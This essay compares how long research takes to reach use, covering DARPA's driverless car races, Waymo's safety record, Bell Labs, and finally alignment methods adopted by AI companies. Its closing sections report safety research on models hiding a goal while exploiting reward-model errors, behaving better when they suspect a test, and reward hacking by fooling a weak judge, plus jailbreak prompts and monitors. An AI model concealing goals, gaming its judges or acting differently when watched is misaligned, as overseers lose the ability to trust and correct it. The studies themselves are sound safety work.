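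Five laser range finders measured the distance to the ground ahead by sending out pulses of light and timing their reflections. The software combined these distances with its estimate of the car's position and tilt to map the height of the ground. If two neighboring points differed too much in height, the software marked an obstacle. A small error in the estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a step, so the team drove the car by hand and adjusted the software using the ground it had safely crossed as examples.

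Stanley's lasers could reliably identify drivable ground only to about 22 meters. At 40 miles an hour, Stanley would cover that distance in 1.2 seconds, too little time to stop. A color camera had a much longer range but could not measure height. The software therefore learned the colors of the ground that the lasers had identified as drivable, and looked for similar colors further ahead in the camera image. If the image showed clear road in the distance, Stanley could drive fast. Otherwise it slowed to a speed at which the lasers' range was enough.

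Stanley kept relearning these colors as it drove, so it could adapt when gray gravel gave way to brown dirt or the light changed. The robot scout's road-finding programs had often failed in such conditions. The Stanford team also started testing early. It formed in July 2004 and had a complete rough version driving that December, ten months before the race. DARPA said all the vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing and called the event largely a software race.

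### Driving in traffic

DARPA held the Urban Challenge on November 3, 2007, at a closed air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven finalists had six hours to drive about 60 miles for prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. This time DARPA also paid some teams up to $1 million each in advance, so the contest was partly an ordinary research program. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, Stanford's Junior came second and Virginia Tech's Odin third. Cornell, the University of Pennsylvania and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also finished.

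Stanley could treat almost everything around it as stationary. In 2007 the vehicles shared the streets with one another and with human-driven cars, and had to obey California's traffic laws. At a four-way stop, a vehicle had to detect which car had arrived first, wait its turn, and decide what to do if nobody moved. It also had to merge into moving traffic, park, and find another route when a road was blocked.

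A driverless car in traffic has to detect objects in every direction. Team DAD, which entered the 2005 race, had built a rotating sensor with 64 lasers to do this. Its vehicle covered only 26 miles, but the team's company, Velodyne, then sold the sensor to other teams, and five of the six finishers in 2007 used it.

The Urban Challenge was still much easier than driving in a real city because it had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Even so, the MIT and Cornell vehicles collided at low speed.

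### What became of the military goal

The armed forces missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin, even though Congress had not required the vehicles to drive themselves. The goal referred to "remotely controlled technology". The armed forces used thousands of small remote-controlled robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly to inspect and destroy bombs, but these were not combat vehicles. The Army's Future Combat Systems program, which was to supply larger unmanned vehicles, ended in 2009.

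DARPA had some early evidence of military interest. Oshkosh transferred technology from TerraMax to a supply truck and demonstrated it to the Army in January 2006. But that year DARPA acknowledged that military vehicles would have to work close to soldiers in places such as cities, which was much harder than crossing an empty desert.

### From the races to paying passengers

In 2009 Google started a driverless car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. It hired other veterans of the races, including Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007. The engineers kept the combination of lasers, cameras, radar and detailed maps. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. On October 8, 2020, 15 years to the day after Stanley's win, Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public.

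Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) in *Rise of the machines*. Waymo added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By September 2026 it served 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. In October the company added nearly 250 square miles in five areas, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

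Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and planned to reach a million by the end of the year, according to SFist (2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts its driverless rides in California that September at about 357,000 a week. This was a record, and September's total was 50 percent higher than a year earlier, but the weekly rate was only 8 percent above its previous peak, in April. At September's rate in California, Waymo would have needed about 640,000 rides a week elsewhere to reach a million.

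Several competitors had dropped out. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these crashes were enough to shut down the companies' programs. Amazon's Zoox had 105 demonstration vehicles in August 2026 and had just received permission to charge for rides, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Tesla was developing a robotaxi service, and Baidu and other companies ran driverless taxis in Chinese cities.

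### What 132 miles can prove

Safety researchers measure crashes per million miles because even poor drivers seldom crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Teoh works, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough that a driver would normally report them to the police. The human rate is about one such crash every 246,000 miles.

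Suppose a car crashes *r* times per million miles on average, and each mile is equally dangerous. Its chance of driving 132 miles without a crash is

P = e^(−132r/1,000,000).

| Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers | Chance of 132 miles without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 4.06 | The same | 99.95% |
| 40.6 | 10 times as many | 99.5% |
| 406 | 100 times as many | 95% |
| 4,060 | 1,000 times as many | 59% |

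The race was good evidence that a car could cross difficult ground by itself, which nobody had shown in 2004, but almost no evidence about safety in traffic. A car that crashed a hundred times as often as a human driver would finish the course without a crash 19 times out of 20. One run without a crash shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the car has fewer than about 22,700 crashes per million miles, or 5,600 times the human rate. To show that it crashes less often than people do, the car would need to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash.

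By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had 57 or 58, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo also reports 0.67 crashes causing any reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers.

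These are the company's own comparisons. The IIHS study is independent, although it relied on Waymo's mileage figures because no law requires companies to publish them. Its researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and Waymo's overall rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers.

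Waymo's and the IIHS's estimates differ widely in some cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, while the IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes, while the IIHS found a crash rate 4 percent higher than human drivers', though from a small sample. Besides counting different kinds of crashes, the two sources calculate the human rate differently. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of a city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS used the whole urban area, including quieter streets, and may therefore understate Waymo's advantage. Neither study measures safety on freeways.

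Death rates are harder to measure because deaths are rarer. About 1.2 Americans die in road crashes per 100 million miles driven. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower, or about 395 million with one death. Waymo had only just reached that range in 2026. It had also changed its software many times, so its early miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

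### From a working car to a service

A fleet that drives millions of miles encounters situations that tests seldom include. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

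Waymo said at the time that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That is about 380,000 times over the 38 days from the first event to the last, so the 13 failures were roughly one in 29,000. The failure rate on freeways was presumably higher, because most of those trips through construction zones were probably on ordinary streets. Still, an engineer could watch a car pass through hundreds of construction zones without seeing the fault.

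Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. It installed the fix on all its driverless cars between June 16 and June 29. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on June 25. Hubbard puts its return at the end of July, perhaps because passengers had to wait longer. Waymo had already recalled its software in May, after cars drove onto flooded roads.

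Maps also limit how fast a service can grow. DARPA gave the racing teams a route or a road network, but Waymo has to map every city itself and keep the maps current. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts think the safety data is limited too, because the cars have driven only on roads the company had mapped in advance.

Cost hardly mattered in the races, because each team needed only one or two vehicles and sponsors paid for the equipment. Velodyne's early 64-laser sensor cost about $75,000, more than most cars. A taxi service also has running costs once its cars work. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. Waymo staff also helped the cars remotely 161,824 times that quarter, or about four times per 100 rides.

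The need for government permission probably explains little of the wait before 2020, because Arizona placed few limits on driverless cars. Cellular telephony, by contrast, could not start without frequencies from the federal government. By 2026, rules had more influence on where driverless car companies could expand. In August, California's regulator approved a larger Waymo service area covering 18 counties. *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a proposal in Washington, DC, to limit each company to 200 vehicles.

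Federal rules in 2026 mostly concerned a car's equipment. Waymo had started with ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels, but Zoox's vehicle needed an exemption because it has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* limits the exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. It also sets up a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first federal standards for how well a driverless car must drive, which the government still lacked after nearly six years of Waymo's public service.

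### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used prizes again in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from August 2023 to August 2025. Teams built systems that search software for security flaws and patch them without human help. DARPA planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs.

In the final, the seven remaining systems together found 86 percent of the planted flaws and patched 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the $4 million first prize. The contest explains only part of the improvement, because the commercial language models the teams used also became much better during that year.

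The finalists agreed to publish their code, and DARPA offered another $1.4 million for adapting the systems to software that real organizations depend on. By 2026 members of Team Atlanta had found new flaws in open-source programs with their system. But the teams had built their systems for the contest's cloud computers, so the systems were awkward to run elsewhere. There is little evidence that outside programmers routinely relied on them, so it is doubtful whether they had reached first use.

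These systems nevertheless face a much easier test of reliability than a driverless car does. A system can prove that a flaw exists by supplying an input that makes the program crash, and a programmer can check a patch before installing it. If the system misses a flaw, the software is no worse than before. People can therefore try such a system without first collecting evidence on the scale of the millions of miles needed for a driverless car.

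### What the prizes sped up

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First desert race (March 2004) | Desert demonstration (October 2005) | 19 months |
| Desert demonstration (October 2005) | Demonstration in traffic (November 2007) | about 2 years |
| Desert demonstration (October 2005) | First use by the public (October 2020) | 15 years |
| Demonstration in traffic (November 2007) | First use by the public (October 2020) | about 13 years |
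| AI Cyber Challenge announced (August 2023) | Final demonstration (August 2025) | 2 years |

The desert prizes probably shortened the time it took to reach a demonstration. They attracted people whom DARPA's contracts had not reached. The 43 teams at the 2005 qualifying event had more than 1,000 members, many of whom worked in their own time. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the second race, plus the prize. This was less than the first phase of its robot scout had cost, even without adjusting for inflation, but the teams and their sponsors paid for the vehicles.

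It is uncertain how much the contests sped up progress, because we don't know what the same researchers would have built with ordinary grants. Some of the progress between the two races came from having more time, since teams had only about a year to prepare for the first one. Carnegie Mellon had also worked on driverless vehicles since the 1980s, and lasers, computers and satellite positioning were improving anyway.

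The races affected the lag to use more indirectly. DARPA credits them with creating a research community that made fleets of driverless vehicles "a near certainty" within the first quarter of the century. That claim is fair for taxis, because Google hired the leaders of its driverless car project from this community and Velodyne developed its sensor for the races. Without the races, Google might have started later or needed longer to assemble a team. DARPA offered the prizes to advance driverless military vehicles, but the armed forces gained much less.

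DARPA could have offered a prize for putting driverless cars into public use, such as one for the first team to carry the public for a million miles with fewer crashes than human drivers. But the winner would have had to pay for more than a decade of work first, and a $2 million prize would have covered very little of it. Unlike Google, most of the university teams that entered the races could not afford to work that long without the prize money.

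## Whether owning the first user shortened the lag

Google and then Waymo paid for driverless cars until they were ready for passengers, and Waymo runs the taxi service itself. AT&T similarly owned both Bell Labs and the telephone network, while DARPA had to find users elsewhere. If owning the first user shortens the lag, Bell Labs' results should have come into use sooner than DARPA's.

| Case | Idea | Demonstration | First use | Widespread use | First user | Slowest stage |
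|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor (Bell Labs) | No design before the demonstration | December 1947 | December 1952 to 1953 | By 1958, in hearing aids | Hearing aid owners and AT&T's exchanges | Making it reliable |
| Cellular telephony (Bell Labs) | December 1947 | About 1971 | January 1979 | By 2000 | Customers in the Chicago trial | Waiting for components, then for permission |
| Packet switching (ARPA) | 1962 | October 1969 | 1972 | About 1985, in research | Researchers with ARPA funding | Waiting for more computers and users |
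| Unix (Bell Labs) | 1969 | 1969 | Second half of 1971 | 1979 to 1984, in universities | Patent department typists | Spreading to other organizations |
| Continuous speech recognition (DARPA) | 1971 | 1976 | 1997 | No firm date | Buyers of dictation software | Finding better methods and faster computers |
| FRESH naval planner (DARPA) | October 1983 | June 1986 | 1987 | Navy only | Pacific Fleet staff | Writing the software |
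| Robot scout (DARPA) | October 1983 | 1987, cross-country | Never | Never | None | Interpreting camera images |
| DART transport planner (DARPA) | By July 1990 | July 1990 | January 1991 | Military only | Military transportation command | Building the prototype |
| Driverless taxis (DARPA races, then Google) | No single date | 2005 in the desert, 2007 in traffic | October 2020 | Not yet | The public in Phoenix | Handling rare events safely |

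Bell Labs took about two years to get Unix from demonstration to first use, five to six years for the transistor, and seven to eight for cellular telephony. DARPA's results either reached use about as fast as Unix or took much longer than all three. DART, FRESH and packet switching came into use within three years. Speech recognition took 21 years, driverless taxis took at least 13, and the Army never used the robot scout.

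Bell Labs was not clearly faster than DARPA, but the technologies differ so much that ownership could have shortened Bell Labs' lags without making them shorter than DARPA's. There are three possible explanations for the length of the lags. A laboratory owned by its first user may learn early what the user needs and have no buyer to persuade. A strong program manager may achieve the same result by bringing researchers and users together. Or neither may matter much, because everyone has to wait for components, permission and the replacement of old equipment.

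### What Bell's managers said about their own arrangement

Mervin Kelly thought Americans paid plenty of attention to research and mass production but too little to the work between them. According to Pierce, Kelly treated everything from basic research to manufacture as one process and called it "organized creative technology". Jack Morton, who had led the transistor's development, called innovation "a total process", of which a discovery, a product, a manufacturing technique and a market were only parts. He thought people who hadn't sold anything hadn't innovated. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, put the customer first in a message that Bell Laboratories (1950) printed for its staff. He wrote that "the service idea comes before the technology".

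The journalist and historian Jon Gertner still finds this persuasive. In *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026), he suggests that the laboratories' "ultimate secret" was their connection to a manufacturer and a working network. Researchers knew that AT&T would use their ideas if the ideas were good enough. Morris Tanenbaum, for example, made a new kind of silicon transistor one evening in March 1955 and wrote in a notebook that it should be "a cinch to make".

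The notebook shows that a Bell researcher was thinking about the factory, but not that the researcher knew much about it. Bell's engineers had wrongly expected the first transistors to be easy to mass-produce.

Most of the scientists stayed out of the later stages, a policy Kelly defended in a 1950 speech quoted in Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. Mainly the systems engineers learned what the telephone companies needed. An organization that wanted to copy this would need a friendly deployer and people whose job is to know both the research and the deployer's needs.

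Owning the deployer didn't remove the need to persuade it. Pierce quotes Frederick Kappel, a former chairman of AT&T, who recalled after Kelly's death that he was "always and forever pushing the operating management" to adopt new things, and that this caused a lot of heated arguments. Kelly twice offered to resign because AT&T was not giving important work enough money, and got the money both times. The president of an independent laboratory could not have put that kind of pressure on a customer. But the arrangement worked partly because Kelly was unusually forceful, and a milder president in the same position might have waited longer.

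An in-house deployer can also put something into service that customers don't want. AT&T owned the laboratory, the factory and the network, so it could offer the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, without persuading another company. Few customers took it, and Gertner calls it too expensive and clunky for its day. Morton called another project, carrying calls on very short radio waves, a "serious failure" because there was no economic need for it yet. An outside buyer might have turned down both projects earlier.

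### Philips and Xerox

Philips, the Dutch electronics company, also had its own research laboratory, factories and product divisions. It made transistors early and had a strong position in Europe by the early 1950s, but competitors had overtaken it by the end of the decade (Davids and Verbong, 2006, *Intraorganizational Alignment and Innovation Processes*).

The Philips division that made vacuum tubes also made transistors, and it would produce junction transistors only by the alloy process, which the American company RCA was developing. RCA's process was late, so Philips did not start production until 1954. Other divisions then had to wait for transistors that could handle high frequencies and more power. Philips may have been right to wait for a better process, since Western Electric did not introduce alloy transistors until 1955. Even so, Philips researchers could not get a device to users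 inside the company until another division agreed to make it.

Philips's own divisions took between 22 and 36 percent of its transistors in the late 1950s, and outside customers took the rest. The company was not ready when industrial demand grew. It had chosen not to make computers and knew little about them, and exclusive contracts with IBM limited its dealings with other computer makers. Davids and Verbong also blame the company's structure, which made it hard to adapt transistors to customers' needs. In-house users probably helped Philips start early, but they could not teach it what computer makers wanted.

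Bell Labs had a branch in the transistor factory at Allentown, whereas RCA's laboratory and factory were far apart. Davids and Verbong cite research by Hyungsub Choi showing that this distance held back RCA's work on transistors. Contact between the people who design a device and the people who make it may therefore matter more than whether one company owns both the laboratory and the factory.

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) is a useful test because the same laboratory, under the same parent company, produced two very different results. PARC had a working laser printer in 1971, and Xerox brought one to market in 1977. Xerox already made and sold copiers, so it could use much of the same manufacturing, management and sales staff for printers, and the printer became a profitable business.

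PARC also built a personal computer, the Alto, in 1973. Its users could work with windows and a mouse instead of typing every command, and the researchers relied on it every day, much as the inventors of Unix relied on their own system. But Xerox did not sell computers to individuals. The Star, an office computer it based on PARC's work, came out in 1981 and sold poorly. Most people first used PARC's ideas in products from Microsoft and Apple, which released the Macintosh in 1984.

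Xerox took about six years to sell the printer and eight to sell the computer, so the lags to a first sale were similar, but what followed was different. Belonging to a company that could deploy its research seems to have helped PARC a great deal when a result fitted the company's business, but very little otherwise. AT&T made much the same choice as Xerox when it declined to take over the ARPANET.

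### Whether a program manager can do the deployer's job

In a 2021 proposal for a private organization modeled on DARPA, Ben Reinhardt argued that DARPA is easier to imitate than Bell Labs. In Reinhardt's account, the great industrial laboratories depended on three conditions: their parent companies had monopoly profits, the labs worked on technology that would obviously sell if anyone could make it work, and the parent companies needed that technology to protect themselves from a serious threat. AT&T, for example, had to keep improving its service or give the government a reason to break it up.

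Reinhardt thinks people often overlook the threat. Putting an invention into use takes hard work inside the company, and managers seldom do it unless they feel they must. Neither a new policy nor a change in company culture can create all three conditions, so Reinhardt expects close copies of Bell Labs to fail. An organization like DARPA can instead hire program managers and pay researchers elsewhere, without first owning a telephone network.

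It still needs a patient source of money. Reinhardt concedes this, and thinks DARPA can survive with only 5 to 10 percent of its programs succeeding because the US government values military superiority so highly. Richardson found a much higher success rate, 67 percent, for the programs of 1991. Reinhardt probably means large successes, whereas Richardson counted a program as a success if even one product reached the armed services.

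The ARPANET supports the idea that a program manager can replace a deployer. Lawrence Roberts could insist that reluctant universities connect, because ARPA paid for their computers. The developers of FRESH also had users close by, naval officers who tried each version.

Owning the first user shortens the lag only if the users depend on the manager for money or already want the result. The universities Roberts worked with needed ARPA's support, and the fleet FRESH was meant for had too much planning work. The Army did not want a robot scout, and the project's managers could not use funding to change that.

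DARPA program managers also serve short terms. Roberts stayed until 1973, longer than usual, and saw researchers start to rely on the network. Packet switching then took about 13 more years to become ordinary among researchers, under other managers and other agencies. At AT&T, by contrast, the same operating companies could install, maintain and reorder a device for decades.

Reinhardt is probably right that a new organization could copy DARPA more easily than Bell Labs, but an organization that is easier to start may not get its results into use any faster. DARPA's parent department also includes the armed services and can sometimes order them to adopt something, as the Pentagon did with the SPEAKeasy radio. A private imitator would lack that advantage.

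### Components, permission and old equipment

If technical obstacles determined the lag, very different organizations should have reached the same point at about the same time, and at least three times they did. Sonotone sold a hearing aid with a transistor in December 1952, and AT&T's exchanges were using transistors by 1953. Donald Davies's packet network in Britain was working between 1969 and 1971, and the ARPANET sent its first message in 1969. Cellular service opened in Tokyo in 1979, the same year as the Chicago trial.

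But these organizations may have finished at about the same time partly because they copied one another. Sonotone used Bell's transistor technology under license, Roberts learned about packet switching from a member of Davies's group, and Japan could study AT&T's published cellular design. Still, if one of them had a much better way of organizing research, it might have got far ahead of the others, and none did. The most likely reason is that components they needed were missing.

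Organizations had more influence on the lag once the components existed. Refusals by AT&T and the military delayed packet switching by up to four years, and the FCC probably delayed cellular service by four to eight. These delays are large parts of the lags in the table. For example, cellular telephony was first used seven to eight years after it was demonstrated, and AT&T might have cut about four of those years if the FCC had acted promptly.

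The effect of installed equipment is harder to separate from the effect of ownership, because a company that owns the first user usually owns the old equipment too. AT&T decided which equipment Bell Labs' inventions had to work with and when to replace its relays. Invention & Technology points out that no competitor could beat AT&T to a telephone improvement. Gertner considers this lack of competition a luxury that let engineers work on hard problems for decades, but it also gave AT&T less reason to hurry.

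According to Invention & Technology, Bell Labs began work on lasers and optical systems in the 1950s, and this led to nationwide fiber-optic lines in the 1980s. Some of the delay was technical, since the available glass was not good enough and Bell Labs had to develop its own. A company with rivals might have deployed fiber sooner, or it might have stopped funding the research long before there was anything to deploy.

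### After the first user

AT&T owned or controlled nearly all the long-distance facilities in the country, so its decisions almost entirely determined whether telephone equipment came into widespread use. It had less influence over the spread of inventions that were also useful elsewhere. Most transistors went into other companies' products, and by 1978 most Unix systems were outside the Bell System.

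The microchip shows that a company can own the first user and still fall behind. According to *From Bell Labs to Silicon Valley* (2007), Bell Labs had originated almost all the silicon technology that went into the microchip, but engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it. In December 1956 a Western Electric patent engineer sent William Shockley's new company an unpublished Bell Labs paper on using a layer of oxide to mask parts of a silicon surface. Some of Shockley's employees soon left to found Fairchild, and within about two years both Fairchild and Texas Instruments had microchips. AT&T had agreed in 1956 to stay out of the computer business, which probably gave it less reason to make circuits as small as possible.

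An in-house deployer can therefore help with first use but do little for widespread use. The licenses and the 1952 symposium probably did more to spread the transistor than AT&T's own purchases did. An organization that copied only the in-house deployer would miss this part of Bell Labs' success.

### Why large companies gave up this kind of research

MIT Technology Review's *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* (1997) compares the cost of Bell Labs to a tax people paid on every long-distance call. A company with competitors cannot charge such a tax for long, because its customers will leave for a cheaper rival. Reinhardt also cites *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), in which Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi argue that foreign competition and shareholder pressure to specialize made companies narrow their research toward work more directly related to their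 products.

Bell Labs changed in this way after the 1984 breakup. Its vice president for research, Arno Penzias, kept the old system for a few years but reorganized the laboratories in 1990 to serve more immediate business needs. Robert Dynes, a superconductor expert who left for a university, told Invention & Technology that relevance to the company's business had become the important measure. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* reports that the physical sciences' share of the work fell from about 80 percent to about half, while software and networking grew.

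These changes brought researchers closer to the people who would use their work, which may well have shortened the average lag. But a laboratory can also shorten its average lag by dropping every project that would take 20 years, without speeding up any of the others. Under the later rules, Kelly might not have been able to hire physicists to study solids eleven years before the transistor. A short average lag is therefore a poor goal for a research organization that doesn't also count the ideas it never pursued.

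In 2021, Reinhardt saw AI research as the main exception to this decline. A few very profitable companies were paying for it, and better machine learning improved products they already sold.

### What a fair test would need

These cases cannot show how much an in-house deployer shortens the lag. The table has only nine cases, most of them included because they became famous, and the Bell Labs cases are all successes. Nobody gave similar projects to laboratories with and without a deployer and measured how long each took to reach use.

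The limited harm from failure may explain the short lags better than ownership does. Unix, FRESH, DART and the early ARPANET all came into use within three years of a demonstration, and a failure in any of them did little harm. Electronic exchanges and driverless taxis had to be far more reliable. Low risk was not enough by itself, since dictation software took 21 years even though its mistakes do little harm. In that case the program had demonstrated something much more limited than what people wanted to buy.

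The breakup of AT&T offers a possible test. The local telephone companies became independent in 1984, while AT&T kept its long-distance network and most of Bell Labs. Bell Labs therefore no longer shared an owner with the main users of its local equipment, but it still did with the main user of its long-distance equipment. A historian could measure the lag from demonstration to first use for both kinds of equipment before and after 1984. If owning the user shortens the lag, lags for local equipment should have grown relative to those for long-distance equipment. However, AT&T also faced more competition in long-distance service after the breakup, which could have produced the same difference by shortening the long-distance lags.

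## Alignment methods put to use inside AI companies, 2017 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ alignment researchers and also train and publicly release AI models. Each company can therefore use its own researchers' work in its products, as AT&T did with work from Bell Labs.

Several methods published since 2022 were first used within about six months of publication. Learning from human preferences took about five years, partly because OpenAI did not sell a language model for the first three of those years. No company has reported training a released model with debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018.

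The first paper on an alignment method usually includes an experiment, so this section uses its date for both the idea and the demonstration. The date of first use is when a company first publicly released a model it had trained, protected or tested with the method.

### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at Google's DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The researchers wanted to train programs on tasks for which a scoring rule was hard to write. A person watched pairs of short clips of the program's behavior and chose the better clip in each pair. A second program, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices and scored the first program, which trained to raise its score. A simulated robot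 learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices.

With a language model, people compare two answers to the same request. OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. In January 2022 it switched its customers by default to InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions better. Some customers had already been trying such models for more than a year. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

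Even this well-known first use is hard to date. OpenAI's later index of its models lists the early instruction-following models it sold as trained to imitate good answers, without a reward model. The first model it lists as trained with a reward model came out in late November 2022, the same week as ChatGPT. The lag from first paper to first use is therefore about four and a half years if the early models count and nearly five and a half if they don't.

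In 2017 language models were too weak to follow most instructions, whatever the training method, so training them on human preferences was not practical until better models existed. The ARPANET was similarly delayed until there were more computers worth connecting. Once OpenAI had a model to sell, it took at most two and a half years to put the method to use. By 2023, about six years after the first paper, Anthropic, Google and Meta were also training their assistants on human preferences, and the method was in widespread use.

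### Written principles and classifiers

Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022. The method replaces people's judgments about harmful answers with a model's own, based on a written list of principles. For example, if the model is asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi network and explains how, it then criticizes its answer using one of the principles, notes that this would be an illegal intrusion, and writes a new answer that declines. Anthropic trains the model on many of these rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. Anthropic released Claude, an assistant trained this way, in March 2023, three months after the paper.

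In January 2025 Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes classifiers, programs separate from the main model that read requests and answers and block those on subjects such as making chemical weapons. Researchers wrote down what to allow and what to forbid, had a model produce many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. They then tried 10,000 prompts designed to trick the model into giving dangerous help. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and raised the cost of running the model by about 24 percent.

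Anthropic began using constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, less than four months after publishing the paper that described them. Filters for harmful text already existed, and OpenAI had offered one to its customers by 2022, so the short lag applies only to the improved training method. Adoption was probably also faster because a company can add a classifier to a finished model. Bell Labs had the same advantage with devices that fitted the existing telephone network.

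### Interpretability in audits

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing by examining the numbers inside it. In March 2025 Anthropic described a test of whether this could expose a hidden goal. Its researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed, having only been able to send the model messages and read the replies.

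That September, Anthropic first used interpretability in its pre-release tests of a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to recognizing a test. When they suppressed them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic also used interpretability to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026.

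The lag was six months counting from the auditing experiment, but about two years counting from October 2023, when Anthropic showed that it could separate a small language model's activity into recognizable features. The later audits built on the 2023 work.

By August 2026 OpenAI was using models' internal activity to monitor them during training as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that check this activity at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computation and examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

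### Debate, which has not reached a released model

In May 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety via Debate*, which proposed having two models argue before a judge who may know less than either of them. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so the honest side would tend to win. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 89 percent when two debaters chose them.

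Experiments with language were less encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from 2022 in which human debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. In a 2023 study, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also describes the results so far as mixed.

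Most of those studies tested whether debate helped a judge, but Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model. They were trying to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted. One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem, and another copy criticized the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If it accepted the solution six of the eight times, for example, the solver received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model without a critic. For both models, they used the correct answers only to measure the results. They trained a third model by checking its answers against the correct ones, which showed roughly the best result that training with a judge could produce.

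Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its scores kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge about as reliable as before for much longer.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Checked against correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the accuracy gap between training with the weak judge and training with the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The gain was small, but accuracy held up as training continued, which matters more because a developer without the correct answers could not tell when to stop.

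The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but they concede that a short limit may also keep the critic from explaining a real error. They think debate training will lead to a fooled judge unless developers restrict the players. They cite a similar experiment by another group in which the critic did learn to win with false objections.

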